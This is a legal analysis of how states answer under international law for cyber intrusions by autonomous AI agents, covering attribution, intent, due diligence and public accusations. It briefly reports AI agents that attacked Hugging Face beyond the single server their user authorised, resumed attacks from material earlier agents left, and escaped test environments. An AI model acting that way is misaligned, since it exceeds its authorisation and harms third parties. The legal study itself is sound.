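States have agreed that international law applies in cyberspace (Chatham House, 2026), so the ordinary routes of attribution are available. Chen and colleagues, a joint group of Chinese and European experts, also work from the Articles on State Responsibility.

Article 4 covers state organs, including ministries, courts, armed forces and intelligence services. A body without official status also counts as an organ if it depends completely on the state and is merely its instrument.

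Article 5 covers bodies outside the state's structure that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority, such as a company that runs a prison. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a non-binding guide by international experts on how existing law applies to cyber operations, gives the example of a private company with legal authority to spy by cyber means.

Under Article 7, a state is responsible when its officials, or bodies it has empowered to exercise governmental authority, exceed their orders while acting in an official capacity. In the *Caire* case (1929), Mexican soldiers killed a French boarding-house owner after trying to extort money from him. Mexico was responsible regardless of the soldiers' orders because they had been in uniform and had used their barracks.

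A state is not normally responsible for what private people do. Article 8 makes an exception for a person or group acting on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. Article 7 does not apply to them. The state is responsible for their unauthorised conduct if it was incidental to the mission, but not if it clearly went beyond the mission.

Article 11 covers private conduct that a state acknowledges and adopts as its own, which requires more than approval. In 1979 militants seized the US embassy in Tehran. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), which settles disputes between states, held in 1980 that the occupation became Iran's act once its leaders had endorsed it and decided to prolong it.

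### How much control is enough

The leading case on control is *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986). The United States had armed, trained and financed the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, and Nicaragua asked the ICJ to hold the United States responsible for their abuses against civilians. The Court refused, holding that Nicaragua had to prove the United States had effective control of the particular operations in which the abuses took place. Even a decisive role in financing the contras, selecting their targets and planning their whole campaign was not enough by itself.

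The Court still held the United States responsible for its own conduct, including laying mines in Nicaraguan waters and supporting the contras. A state can therefore break the law by helping a group without being responsible for everything the group does.

In 1999 the appeals chamber of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia adopted a looser test in the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb convicted of crimes against civilians. The judges had to decide whether the war in Bosnia was international, which depended on the link between Bosnian Serb forces and Yugoslavia. They held that an organised military group's acts could be attributed to a state that had overall control of the group. Beyond supplying money and equipment, the state had to help organise, coordinate or plan the group's military activity, but it did not have to direct each operation. For individuals and unorganised groups,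 the judges still required specific instructions from the state or its later public approval.

The ICJ returned to the question in *Bosnia v. Serbia* (2007), which concerned the massacre at Srebrenica. The Court accepted that overall control might be suitable for classifying a conflict, but rejected it as a test of state responsibility because it would make states answer for too much conduct that was not theirs. It found that the massacre was not Serbia's act, because Serbia had neither instructed the killers nor had effective control of the operation. It also found that Serbia had failed in its separate duties to prevent and punish genocide. Effective control has remained the generally accepted test.

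### Software is neither a person nor a group

Article 8 refers to persons and groups, and an AI agent is neither. The International Law Commission also assumes throughout its commentary that a state acts only through people, alone or together. If only the software chose the hospital, there may seem to be no human conduct to attribute to the state.

Haataja argues that autonomous software is a tool. He says autonomy changes people's control over the software but does not break the link between them and its actions, because they set its goal even if they cannot foresee each step. Suppose a state instructs a private group to sabotage one uranium plant, and the group's software also damages a plant in another country because nobody gave it tight enough limits. Haataja would treat the extra damage as incidental to the mission and attribute it to the state.

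Haataja developed this argument with older systems in mind, including Stuxnet and Mayhem. Mayhem won a 2016 contest in which programs attacked and defended software without human help. Its choices often surprised its developers, but it pursued the goal they had given it. Haataja concludes that software cannot act contrary to its instructions, but that is no longer safe to assume. OpenAI's agents noted that their user had authorised only the target server, then attacked Hugging Face anyway. The tool view can still hold if it rests on the decision to use the agent rather than on the agent's obedience.

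Boutin argues in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* that lawyers must first identify the human conduct that contributed to the breach. If an operator uses image recognition only as a visual aid, the relevant conduct is the operator's. With an air-defence system in automatic mode, the operator may have too little time and information to intervene meaningfully, so the relevant conduct is the decision to deploy the system and set its limits. A system that recommends targets falls between these cases, and the relevant conduct depends on how far the operator can actually assess the recommendations.

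In the hospital case, this reasoning leads to the officer who approved the agent and its mandate, even if a technician was nominally supervising it. It also explains why Article 8's wording matters less than it first appears to, since the software doesn't have to be a person under either Article 4 or Article 8. Article 4 covers an officer who launched the agent, and if a contractor launched it, the question under Article 8 is whether the state instructed or controlled the contractor.

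Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, agrees that a commander's decision to use an autonomous weapon is enough for attribution to the state under existing law. But unlike Boutin, she argues that international responsibility does not require proof of a causal link. This disagreement rarely matters if an officer launched the agent, since the intrusion would not otherwise have happened. It could matter if one agent resumed an attack using material that another had left behind, as happened inside OpenAI on 19 July.

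### Treating the agent like a state organ

Pacholska also proposes treating future weapons as agents of the state if they could rewrite their own rules of operation beyond a preset framework. Their conduct would then be attributed to the state as if they were its organs. In support, she cites a 1949 ICJ opinion that defined a UN agent broadly, as any person through whom the organisation acts. She acknowledges that the Court had humans in mind and that her proposal is not current law.

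Her reason is fairness to commanders. If a state's responsibility depends on a commander's wrongful conduct, the commander may be punished for a malfunction in a weapon that had passed its legal review. This concern is reasonable in wartime, when the rules impose duties on those who plan attacks. It is weaker for rules that require no fault, because a state can be responsible under them even if no one has grounds to punish the commander.

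The proposal also complicates rules that depend on intent. According to the Commission, a breach may depend on what the relevant "organs or agents" intended or knew. If an AI agent counted as one of them, a claimant could argue that its written reasoning was evidence of the state's own purpose. Pacholska does not want to give machines moral agency, but she leaves open how the rules for human organs would apply to them. Article 7's exception for private conduct would be especially hard to apply, because software cannot act in a private capacity.

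Boutin considers treating a highly autonomous system as acting on a state's instructions under Article 8, but finds this problematic because it would encourage people to think of AI systems as independent agents with legal personality. States don't need to take that risk as long as the system's acts can be attributed to them through a human decision to deploy it.

### The Tripartite Attribution Framework

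*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) restates the Tripartite Attribution Framework, which treats deployment as the act that triggers state responsibility under Article 4. The framework separates three findings, none of which establishes another: which state's system acted, which unit or commander deployed it, and whether the commander who authorised it knew or should have known what kind of acts it would carry out.

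Malik and colleagues applied this to three operations, including NotPetya, destructive malware that spread worldwide from Ukraine in 2017, and Volt Typhoon, a campaign against American infrastructure that US agencies attribute to China.

| Operation | Whose system acted | Who deployed it | Command responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | Strong evidence | Not established | Not established |
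| NotPetya | Resolved | Undocumented | Undocumented |
| Volt Typhoon | Weak evidence | Undocumented | Cannot be resolved |

The framework is right to focus on deployment, but it requires more evidence than Article 4 does. Its second finding requires an authorisation record that identifies the unit or commander. Under Article 4, a court could infer from other evidence that a state organ ran the operation, without knowing who signed the order. In the NotPetya case, a US indictment named six officers of Russian military intelligence. If a court accepted the evidence against them, it could attribute the attack to Russia even though the authorisation remained secret.

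The third finding comes from the law on individual commanders' criminal guilt, but a claim against a state does not require such guilt. The cases are also imperfect tests of the theory. Malik and colleagues call Volt Typhoon the most AI-intensive of the three, but Microsoft's 2023 report on the campaign described hands-on-keyboard activity by human operators.

A companion paper by Nayak, Malik and colleagues, *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026), proposes treaty language that would make a state responsible for harm its system causes within the limits of its authorisation, even if no human chose the target. The state would escape responsibility if it showed both that the harm came from an action outside the system's programmed limits and that people had enough control over the system when they deployed it.

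They measure that control with a weighted score from 0 to 1. Understanding the system and being able to predict it each count for 25 percent, the ability to override it for 30 percent, and the time to intervene and the ability to audit it for 10 percent each. The score must exceed:

0.70*π* + 0.30(1 − 1/*R*)

Here *π* is the probability that the most civilian-looking target really is civilian, and *R* is the lowest acceptable ratio of military advantage to harm. With *R* set at 15, the threshold for wholly civilian targets is 0.98. A hypothetical well-governed system scores 0.91, and none of the 11 real operations scores above 0.66. Nayak and colleagues describe the weights and the value of *R* as illustrative.

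The exception could weaken existing law. If a military unit authorised an agent only against targets with at most a 90 percent chance of being civilian, the threshold would be low enough for the imaginary system to pass. If the agent then broke its programmed limits and entered a hospital, the state might be able to invoke the exception. Article 7 does not excuse a state when its military unit departs from orders, and it is hard to see why the state should be excused when the unit's software does so.

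### One hospital and three operators

| Operator | Route | Is the intrusion the state's act? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military unit | Articles 4 and 7 | Yes | An officer used the agent for purely private ends |
| Contractor with legal authority to spy | Articles 5 and 7 | Yes | The contractor was pursuing its own business |
| Contractor under an ordinary contract | Article 8 | Probably, if the intrusion was incidental to the task | The contractor gave the agent an unrelated goal |
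| Tolerated volunteers | None | No | The state adopted the operation as its own |

The military unit launched the agent as part of its official work, so the intrusion is the state's act even if the general had forbidden any contact with hospitals.

A contractor's acts probably count as the state's under Article 5 if a law authorised it to collect intelligence. Otherwise the hospital's government must show that the state gave the contractor instructions or exercised effective control. In *Bosnia v. Serbia*, the ICJ required instructions for each operation in which violations occurred, but it is unclear how specific they must be. James Crawford, who led the Commission's final work on the Articles, argued that a state that gives open-ended instructions may be responsible for acts incidental to the task or conceivably within its scope.

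On Crawford's view, "gather intelligence on energy firms" would probably cover the hospital, because the agent was looking for a way into a power company. A vague mandate can therefore count against a state, although it may help an individual operator deny criminal intent. But if the contract only asked for regular reports on the energy sector, the state could argue that it never ordered this operation. Evidence that officials could direct the contractor's work and order it to stop would support a finding of effective control.

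If the contractor had added ransomware to make money for itself, Haataja would not attribute that part to the state. Attribution is harder to decide when an agent copies patient records for a side project that nobody assigned. Haataja's reasoning favours attributing the copying to the state, since the contractor launched the agent to serve the state's mission, but a court that focused on the copying itself could decide that it was clearly beyond the mission.

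Volunteers whom the state merely tolerates fail both the effective-control and overall-control tests. Even if the state had given them the agent, the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* would not treat that alone as effective control. A minister's praise for the volunteers would also not be enough to attribute their conduct to the state under Article 11. Tolerating them could still breach the state's separate duty regarding the use of its territory, which the ICJ recognised in the *Corfu Channel* case (1949).

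The same rules apply if the operator did not want the agent to attack anyone. If a government laboratory had run OpenAI's hacking test, the break-in at Hugging Face would probably have been that state's act under Article 4. OpenAI is a private company, and nothing in the published reports suggests that the US government instructed it or controlled the test, so the intrusion does not count as an act of the United States.

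### Where intent returns

Even if the intrusion is a state's act, it may not breach international law. Many lawyers hold that peacetime espionage is not unlawful in itself, so the neutral state might have no claim if the agent only copied files. If the agent disabled the appointments system, the neutral state could argue that the intrusion violated its sovereignty. Haataja explains that a violation of sovereignty does not require intent, so it would not matter that the agent had been looking for energy data. But states disagree about how much harm a violation requires, and the United Kingdom denies that sovereignty is a separate rule in cyberspace.

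The rule against intervention is different because it requires coercion. In *Nicaragua*, the ICJ described this as pressure on choices a state is entitled to make freely, such as its political system or foreign policy. Germany's 2021 position paper states that the intervening state must intend to interfere in the other's internal affairs. Accidentally crashing a hospital's computer system would not qualify. If officials then offered to restore the system in return for a change of policy, their demand would be coercive.

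A state can have a coercive purpose without having chosen the victim. In Dubber and Lazar's example, the agent receives an order to disrupt elections in another country and finds the electoral commission on its own. The order expresses the coercive purpose, so it doesn't matter that no official had heard of the commission.

The authorities conflict on armed attack, which gives the victim state a right of self-defence. In *Oil Platforms* (2003), the United States argued that a missile strike on the tanker *Sea Isle City* and several other incidents amounted to an Iranian attack on the United States. The ICJ observed that the missile, allegedly fired from more than 100 kilometres away, could not have been aimed at that ship and was simply programmed to hit some target in Kuwaiti waters. The Court also found no proof that Iran had laid mines with the specific intention of harming American vessels.

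An agent that picks its own targets resembles that missile. If the agent caused deaths at the hospital, the launching state could argue that it had never aimed at the neutral country. But the ICJ was deciding whether several incidents, some of which the United States had not proved were Iran's work, added up to an attack on the United States. It did not set a general rule that accidental harm can never be an armed attack. Most of the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* experts thought that only an operation's scale and effects determine whether it is an armed attack, even if the operation was espionage that unexpectedly caused serious damage. Their view is better for autonomous agents, because a state could otherwise weaken its victims' right of self-defence by leaving the choice of target to software.

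Genocide requires an intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part, so a coercive purpose is not enough. In *Bosnia v. Serbia*, the ICJ held that a pattern of conduct proves this intent only if the pattern could point to nothing else. An agent might mainly harm one ethnic group simply because its members used the same vulnerable software. The claimant would need stronger evidence about the intent of the people who set the agent's goal or kept the agent running.

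### Honest mistakes and unforeseen choices

In armed conflict, the principle of distinction forbids attacks directed at civilians or civilian objects. Lawyers disagree about whether a state that attacks them by honest mistake breaches this principle. Some argue that the treaty wording is objective, so a mistaken attack is still a breach. Others think directing an attack at civilians implies some intention to do so.

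Pacholska finds modest support for the second view. In 2005 a claims commission for the war between Eritrea and Ethiopia accepted that Eritrean shelling had damaged civilian property, but found no evidence that Eritrea meant to target civilians or otherwise acted unlawfully. The English High Court referred to "intentional attacks" in a 2017 judgment on arms exports, and Israel, New Zealand and the United States have taken similar positions. Pacholska concludes that an honest and reasonable mistake is arguably not a breach if the commander took every feasible precaution.

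Pacholska tests this with the case of villagers who flee towards a military base at night, carrying machetes for protection. An automated defence system identifies them as a threat. In one version, the commander asks human sentries to check, they wrongly confirm that the villagers are hostile, and the commander orders the attack. Pacholska finds no breach, assuming no other precaution was feasible. In the other version, a fully autonomous system fires without this check. She finds that the state has breached its duties because the commander used a system that left out a feasible precaution.

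Suppose the hospital's country is at war, and an agent shuts down the hospital's servers after mistaking them for a military fuel network. On Pacholska's view, the state would have a defence if an officer had checked the target and made the same reasonable mistake. If the officer had left the identification entirely to the agent, the state would need to show that no further check was feasible, because the agent's error does not excuse the officer's failure to check. The state could also argue that the shutdown was not an attack, since experts disagree about whether loss of function without physical damage counts as one.

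Foreseeability also works differently here than in negligence, where a defendant may be excused if the harm was unforeseeable. A commander who cannot foresee whether a weapon will hit only lawful targets cannot meet the duty to distinguish them from unlawful ones. The agent's unpredictability is therefore a reason not to use it and a poor defence afterwards.

Outside armed conflict, a state might argue that its agent's choice was force majeure. Article 23 excuses a breach if an irresistible force or an unforeseen event beyond the state's control made compliance materially impossible. Bad weather that drives a military aircraft into foreign airspace is a typical example. A state cannot use this excuse if its own conduct caused the situation or if it had accepted the risk. If officials launched an agent that they knew might stray from its instructions, the excuse would probably fail on both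 grounds.

Boutin argues that a state can be responsible even before an agent causes harm. States must check that the military AI they develop or buy can comply with their obligations, and wilful blindness about a supplier's product does not excuse them. Test results would therefore be important evidence. If the agent had repeatedly entered unrelated networks during testing, the state could hardly present the hospital intrusion as an honest mistake.

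The Australian Army Research Centre concludes that autonomy raises no new core legal issues in the cyber context but makes violations more likely. One response would be strict liability, which would let the neutral state recover the hospital's losses without proving fault. States accepted a similar rule for damage that space objects cause on the ground, and Canada relied on it in a claim against the Soviet Union after a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite broke up over Canada in 1978. International law has no general equivalent for software, and Boutin notes that strict liability for military AI would require new rules.

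## Due diligence: what a state must do about agents on its territory

If a government merely tolerates volunteers who launch an agent that hacks a hospital abroad, it lacks effective control and the intrusion is not its act. The hospital's country may still have a claim against that government, because many governments hold that a state must not knowingly let anyone use its territory to harm other states. Lawyers call this duty "due diligence".

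A due diligence claim concerns the host state's own failure to act. Jensen and Watts explain in *Due Diligence and the US Defend Forward Cyber Strategy* that the victim state only has to show that the host state knew of harm coming from its territory and did not stop it. The victim state doesn't have to show that an official, or anyone else, chose the target.

### A minefield in the Corfu Channel

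In October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than 40 sailors died. The United Kingdom took Albania to the International Court of Justice, which never established who had laid the mines. But Albania had kept a close watch on the channel, and lookouts on its coast would have seen anyone laying them, so the Court inferred that Albania knew about the minelaying. In 1949 it held Albania responsible for failing to warn ships, and it later set compensation at about £844,000.

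In the Corfu Channel case, the Court identified neither the people who laid the mines nor the ships they hoped to sink. A mine damages whichever ship touches it, and the Court held that Albania should have announced the minefield for the benefit of shipping in general. By analogy, if a state knows of a dangerous agent, not knowing which organisation it would attack is a poor excuse. The case also counts against the argument in *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence*, a policy paper on automated defences, that due diligence depends on identifiable human intent, which autonomous agents put in doubt.

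The Court also held that a state's control of its territory does not by itself prove that it knew, or should have known, what was happening there.

*Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), traces due diligence further back, to the Island of Palmas arbitration of 1928, which treated it as a consequence of sovereignty over territory. In 1941, the tribunal in the Trail Smelter case, which concerned fumes drifting from a Canadian smelter into the United States, held that no state may permit the use of its territory to cause significant injury in another. The ICJ used similar reasoning in 1980, when it held Iran responsible for failing to protect the US embassy in Tehran from militants.

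These cases leave open whether due diligence is a duty in its own right or only a standard for judging how well a state has carried out some other duty. Oyarzábal (2026), in *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report on Due Diligence*, suggests treating the duty not to allow harm as the underlying obligation and due diligence as the standard of conduct. Oyarzábal is a member of the International Law Commission, which took up the subject in 2025 and has not settled it.

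If due diligence is only a standard, the victim state must first find a duty it applies to. In *‘Cyber Due Diligence’*, Coco and de Souza Dias criticise the assumption that states would have no duty to be diligent without a special cyber rule, and describe a patchwork of protective duties instead. One comes from the Geneva Conventions, under which, Chatham House explains, states must not encourage private hackers to break the laws of war, for example by attacking hospitals.

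### Binding law or voluntary norm

Rule 6 of the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* requires a state to exercise due diligence so that nobody uses its territory, or cyber infrastructure under its governmental control, for operations that affect other states' rights and have serious adverse consequences for them. Under Rule 7, the state must take all feasible measures to end such operations. The manual's experts unanimously regarded the duty as existing law.

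Governments have been more cautious when they negotiate together. In 2015 a UN group of governmental experts adopted a norm, which is voluntary, against knowingly letting anyone use a state's territory to commit cyber acts that break international law (paragraph 13(c) of its report). A second group restated the norm in 2021 and added that it applies when a state is aware of such an act or "has been notified in good faith". The state should then take reasonable steps to investigate and stop the activity, but need not monitor everything on its territory.

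Individual governments have gone further in both directions. CCDCOE's *Due diligence*, part of an online legal guide from a NATO-affiliated research centre in Estonia, collects their statements.

| Position | Government | In its own words |
|---|---|---|
| Binding | Netherlands | "an obligation in its own right" |
| Binding | France | "a customary obligation for States" |
| Binding | Japan | "States have a due diligence obligation regarding cyber operations" |
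| Binding | African Union | "every State is under an obligation" |
| Not binding, or not yet | Israel | "does not, at this point in time, translate into a binding rule" |
| Not binding, or not yet | New Zealand | "not yet convinced" |
| Not binding, or not yet | United Kingdom | "not yet State practice sufficient" |
| Not binding, or not yet | United States | "has not identified the State practice" that would support the claim |
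| Undecided | Canada | "continues to study this matter" |

Austria, Czechia, Germany, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland also treat the duty as binding. According to Chatham House, so do most states that have published a position. Chatham House counts Canada among the states that deny the duty is customary law, but Canada's statement leaves the question open.

The two camps disagree less about what a state must do once it has been told of an attack. The United States denies any general legal duty but says that a state notified of harmful activity from its territory "must take reasonable steps to address such activity". South Africa used nearly the same words at the UN in July 2026. The United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), an automatic transcript of that meeting, also records Switzerland asking on behalf of 33 states for further work on due diligence.

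Whether due diligence is a binding duty or a voluntary norm still matters if the host state ignores the notice. France and Switzerland hold that the victim state may then take countermeasures, though France rules out force. A government that considers due diligence only a voluntary norm can complain, expel diplomats or impose lawful sanctions, but it cannot use the host state's inaction to justify an otherwise unlawful response.

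### What a state can know before the agent picks a victim

A state may learn that an operator has given an agent attack tools and told it to enter whatever systems it can, before the agent has chosen a target. The governments that accept the duty disagree about whether this knowledge is enough to trigger it. Canada, which speaks only of an expectation, limits it to activities that are under way or imminent. Norway sees no general obligation to prevent cyber operations. But Ireland expects a state to take reasonable preventive steps if it knows of an identifiable risk that people within its jurisdiction "intend to conduct" harmful activities.

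Ireland's wording would cover the operator who ordered the agent to break in. It fits a badly isolated hacking test less well, because the people running the test do not intend to harm anyone outside. Costa Rica's position suits that case better, though few states have gone as far. It recognises a separate duty to prevent significant cross-border harm, including non-physical harm, even when the activity causing it is lawful.

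A state's failure to stop an agent may also have no legal consequence if the agent does no harm. Costa Rica holds that a state breaches the Corfu Channel duty only if the harm occurs. Under that test, if China had known about the Zhuhai agent and done nothing, the countries whose machines it might have attacked would have had no claim, because the agent compromised nothing.

States also disagree about what a state must know for the duty to apply. Austria, the Netherlands and Norway hold that the duty covers what a state should have known, while New Zealand says that any binding duty should require actual knowledge. Norway adds that a state is more likely to be judged to have had reason to know if the attacker used well-known, easily detected malware. That might apply to an agent that downloads popular attack code, but an agent that varies its methods from victim to victim would be harder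 to detect.

A model provider will often learn of an attack before any government does. It is usually a private company, so its knowledge does not automatically count as the state's. The early alerts at OpenAI, for example, did not by themselves inform the US government.

The position changes when the provider reports to the police or a national cyber agency. Japan gives a credible notification from another state as an example of a warning that triggers the duty, but the 2021 UN wording does not specify who must give notice, and a state can become aware of something from any source. A report that identifies an account, a server and an instruction to break into machines should therefore count as a warning, but a general admission that a company's agents sometimes escape from tests probably should not. If no official opens the report, the state arguably should have known, though New Zealand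 might say that it did not know.

Oyarzábal argues that better technology raises the standard of what a state should know. On that view, a government that has tested powerful models and seen them leave their test environments would find it harder to plead ignorance than one that has never examined them.

### How serious the harm must be

Most governments that accept the duty apply it only to serious harm. Denmark excludes inconvenience and minor disruption. The Netherlands and Czechia do not require physical damage, and Czechia mentions serious consequences for medical facilities. Disabling a hospital's appointments system could therefore qualify, while an unsuccessful network scan would not.

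An agent's mandate may give little idea of how serious the harm will be. The same mandate can lead it to break into a bakery's server or a hospital's, so an official who waits to see which one it enters may act too late. The expected number of break-ins is a better guide, since an agent that enters hundreds of servers at random will probably reach a hospital's.

In a large campaign, the total harm may be serious even if no single breach is serious for any one state. This may have been true of the Cairn campaign against online stores in four countries. None of the positions that CCDCOE collects explains whether a victim state may add up small losses, or whether losses in other countries count.

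The harm must also affect another state's rights. Private hackers do not normally violate international law themselves, but CCDCOE, following the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, says the duty covers their operations if the consequences for another state are serious enough.

### One attack across four countries

Suppose an operator in Country A rents servers in Country C to run an agent's framework. The framework sends each request to a model company in Country B, which returns the next step. The operator has told the agent to find vulnerable servers and break into them. On Monday the agent disables the appointments system of a hospital in Country D, then searches for other victims. The only source address in the hospital's logs is in C.

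| Country | How its government could find out | What D could ask it to do |
|---|---|---|
| C, the servers | D sends it the address | Have the host copy the disks and shut the servers down; identify the customer; check for other victims |
| B, the model provider | The company reports the account, or C finds the API key on the disks | Have the company suspend the account and keep its logs; disclose the operator through legal process |
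| A, the operator | B or C passes on the customer's identity | Make the operator stop the agent; search for copies and stolen credentials; investigate and, if the evidence supports it, prosecute |

C comes first because D can identify it without knowing anything about the operator. The Dutch government says it could ask another country to shut down servers used in an attack, whether or not a state was responsible for it. At least in Norway's view, C could not object that the operator lives elsewhere, because using a state's infrastructure remotely is no different from using it while physically present.

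B might object that nobody attacked from its territory and that the company's model only produced text. This objection is weak if computers in B generated every step of the intrusion, but stronger if the company only has its headquarters in B and runs the model in a fifth country. In that case, D would have to approach the fifth country too, or rely on B's legal power over the company.

State A can do the most about the agent, but it may be the last to learn about it. Austria gives the example of a state that rejects a foreign request to investigate a ransomware group on its territory. Austria considers this refusal a breach of due diligence, even though the victim cannot attribute the attack to that state. State A would be in a similar position if it refused to investigate after receiving good evidence.

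If the provider notices the operator's instruction on Sunday and reports it to B, B learns of it before the agent chooses a target. Austria regards informing the injured state as the minimum a state must do, but no state has been injured yet. B could still warn A and C in time for them to act. It could also publish the technical signs of the attack, much as Albania should have announced the minefield.

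The speed of an attack limits what a state can achieve by intervening. If BabidiGhost's agent took over its 1,093 servers at a steady pace, a state that received notice after one week and shut the operation down two days later would have protected about 740 of them. If an agent finishes in an afternoon, the state can only preserve evidence and prevent the next attack. Shutting down one server may also not be enough, since OpenAI's later agents resumed an attack using material that earlier ones had left behind.

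If C responds slowly, it is responsible for the delay, but the hospital attack does not become C's own act. D may therefore struggle to obtain compensation for the harm the attack caused. In *Bosnia v. Serbia*, the ICJ awarded no money for Serbia's failure to prevent genocide, because nobody had shown that proper action would have prevented the massacre. D would face the same difficulty if the appointments system had failed before C received the notice.

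### Models that anyone can download

If the operator runs a downloaded model on private hardware, as BOSSAI's operator did, B has no account to suspend and no logs to preserve. Stopping the agent and preserving evidence then depend almost entirely on the country where the operator lives and any country whose servers the agent uses. If the operator instead rents the computers that run the model, the hosting company can cut off the agent even though the model's developer cannot.

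D might argue that B should have stopped the developer from publishing the model. Just Security, an online law journal, notes that international law arguably requires states to take care when they allow people to develop and deploy AI agents on their territory. But publishing a general-purpose model is not itself an attack, and knowing that someone might misuse it falls far short of knowing about a particular operation. D would have a better argument if B's officials had seen tests in which the model regularly broke into outside systems and had let the developer publish it without safeguards. Even then, D's argument would depend on a broad duty of prevention, which Costa Rica accepts and Norway does not. Withdrawing the model afterwards would do little about the copies people already had.

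### States that cannot do much

At the UN meeting in July 2026, Kiribati, which has about 120,000 people, said its three delegates covered national cybersecurity, incident response and legal work. If C were that small, D could not expect it to detect an agent on a rented server.

The African Union, Czechia and Switzerland make the duty depend on a state's capacity. Canada would not expect a state with limited technical means to respond to something it had failed to detect, but would expect a response once the state knew. For a small state, that response might be a call to the hosting company and a request for foreign help. Estonia lists accepting assistance as one possible measure. Austria goes further and holds that every state must maintain a minimum of government infrastructure and capacity.

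Adjusting the duty in this way is fair, but it gives attackers a reason to rent servers in states whose governments are least able to act. Colombia told the same UN meeting that the duty should apply equally to all states, whatever their level of technology, and proposed technical cooperation to help weaker states detect misuse. Without that help, an equal duty would mostly put poorer states in breach.

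### Diligence and surveillance

Global Partners Digital (2023), a human rights organisation, lists due diligence among the legal topics with particular consequences for human rights. A government that may be liable for attacks it should have noticed has a reason to watch its networks closely. The operator's instructions are the most useful thing to check when looking for dangerous agents, so officials trying to find them before they choose a victim might demand access to everyone's conversations with AI models, including medical questions, legal problems and journalists' notes.

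The usual reply is that due diligence requires reasonable conduct, not a particular result, so a state that acts sensibly on what it knows does not breach the duty merely because an agent gets past its precautions. Austria, Costa Rica, Czechia and Norway all reject a duty of constant or general monitoring, and Austria adds that states may not use due diligence as an excuse to infringe human rights.

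The reply is convincing as a statement of the law, but less reassuring about how governments will behave. A "should have known" standard still gives governments an incentive to collect more information, and Chatham House includes monitoring cyber activity among the measures a state might take. New Zealand's insistence on actual knowledge would remove much of that incentive, but it would also favour a government that avoids finding out. Liability for ignoring specific, credible reports would be a better compromise. A government that received five complaints about the same server should have known about the agent running on it, without needing to read anybody's prompts.

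## Accusing a government when no official picked the victim

A government can ask another state to shut down a dangerous server without accusing it of anything. Publicly naming that state as the attacker is a political decision, and accusers usually also offer a motive. If an agent chose the victim, they can correctly identify who ran the agent but allege a motive that nobody had.

### How governments decide to name a state

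Intelligence analysts first estimate how likely it is that a particular state was behind an attack. On the scale that US agencies use, "likely" means 55 to 80 percent and "almost certain" means 95 percent or more. Analysts separately rate their confidence as high, moderate or low, depending on the quality of their sources and reasoning. Ministers then weigh the value of an accusation against the risk of exposing those sources or provoking retaliation.

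Analysts may be confident about who ran an operation but less sure of its purpose. Suppose they are 95 percent sure that State A ran an agent found in a power grid, and they think that, if it did, there is a 60 percent chance that someone in A wanted the agent there. The probability that A deliberately entered the grid is then only 57 percent. A minister who announced that A had "almost certainly attacked our grid" would badly overstate the case.

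Officials can accuse a government of knowing about an act without claiming that it directed the act. In September 2026 three US agencies accused four Chinese companies of copying abilities from American AI models, "likely with Chinese government awareness", according to La Nación's *China hits back at US claims of malicious AI distillation* (2026). Awareness falls well short of instruction or control, so it alone would not make the companies' conduct attributable to China.

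Governments often make accusations together. According to a United Nations transcript, Tonga said in July 2026 that it had joined Australia and New Zealand in blaming an affiliate of a known ransomware group for an attack on its health ministry. A joint statement spreads the diplomatic risk and suggests wider agreement, though all the signatories may be relying on one country's intelligence.

An indictment names individuals and usually gives more detail, but defendants rarely stand trial, so courts rarely test the evidence. Sanctions can freeze assets and ban travel without a criminal conviction. After the United States accused 12 Chinese nationals of hacking in March 2025, China's foreign ministry called the accusation groundless and told Washington to stop abusing sanctions (Wang, 2025).

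### What an accuser has to show

The 2015 UN experts' report says that accusations against states "should be substantiated". It warns that tracing an attack to a state's territory or infrastructure may not be enough to blame that state. It also advises governments to consider the wider context, the difficulty of attribution and the extent of the consequences. These are recommendations, and they do not specify how much evidence an accuser needs or who should see it.

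Chen and colleagues found no published national position that treats disclosing the evidence as a legal requirement. Russia comes closest, saying that states should not make public accusations without supplying technical evidence. Germany says that explaining an accusation can make it more legitimate.

Many lawyers think a harsher response should require stronger proof. Estonia asks for reasonable rather than absolute certainty, while Brazil warns that the difficulty of attribution does not justify a lower standard of proof. Among Chen and colleagues, the European members hold that international law sets no particular standard outside a court and that a state bears the risk of being wrong. The Chinese members think a state needs some minimum level of proof before it retaliates. They add that a false accusation may not be unlawful if the accuser takes no further action, although it can damage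 the accuser's credibility.

A government that includes a motive in its accusation should have evidence for the motive too. If it has traced only the machines and the people running them, it can accuse a state of operating the agent and leave the purpose open.

### NotPetya

Governments have already had to describe who was responsible for harming victims nobody individually selected. On 27 June 2017, attackers distributed the destructive NotPetya malware through an update to M.E.Doc, an accounting program widely used in Ukraine. It spread automatically through company networks. The victims included the Danish shipping company Maersk, the American drug maker Merck, a hospital group in Pennsylvania and Russia's own state oil company, Rosneft. A US estimate put the total damage at about $10 billion.

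In February 2018 the British government blamed the Russian military for the NotPetya attack. Its cyber security agency considered the Russian military "almost certainly" responsible. Britain said the main targets were Ukraine's financial, energy and government sectors, and that the malware's "indiscriminate design" caused the wider damage. It called the release reckless. The White House also called the attack "reckless and indiscriminate", and described it as part of a Russian effort to destabilise Ukraine.

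The two governments therefore alleged that Russia had acted purposely against Ukraine and recklessly towards everyone else. Neither claimed that Russia had wanted to hit Maersk, and neither identified a rule of international law that Russia had broken. The United States imposed sanctions the following month, and the European Union did so in 2020.

In October 2020, a US indictment charged six Russian officers with intentionally damaging protected computers, including those of the Pennsylvania hospitals. Diplomats had spoken of recklessness, but prosecutors could allege intent because the officers had allegedly released malware designed to destroy data on any machine it reached.

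The word "reckless" would suit many agent attacks, because it lets an accuser blame a state for harming a victim without claiming that anyone picked it. But calling an attack reckless is still a claim about what officials knew. NotPetya's developers built it to spread and destroy, so the danger was obvious to them. If officials had sent an agent only to collect data, an accuser would need other evidence that they knew of the danger, such as records showing that the agent had strayed before.

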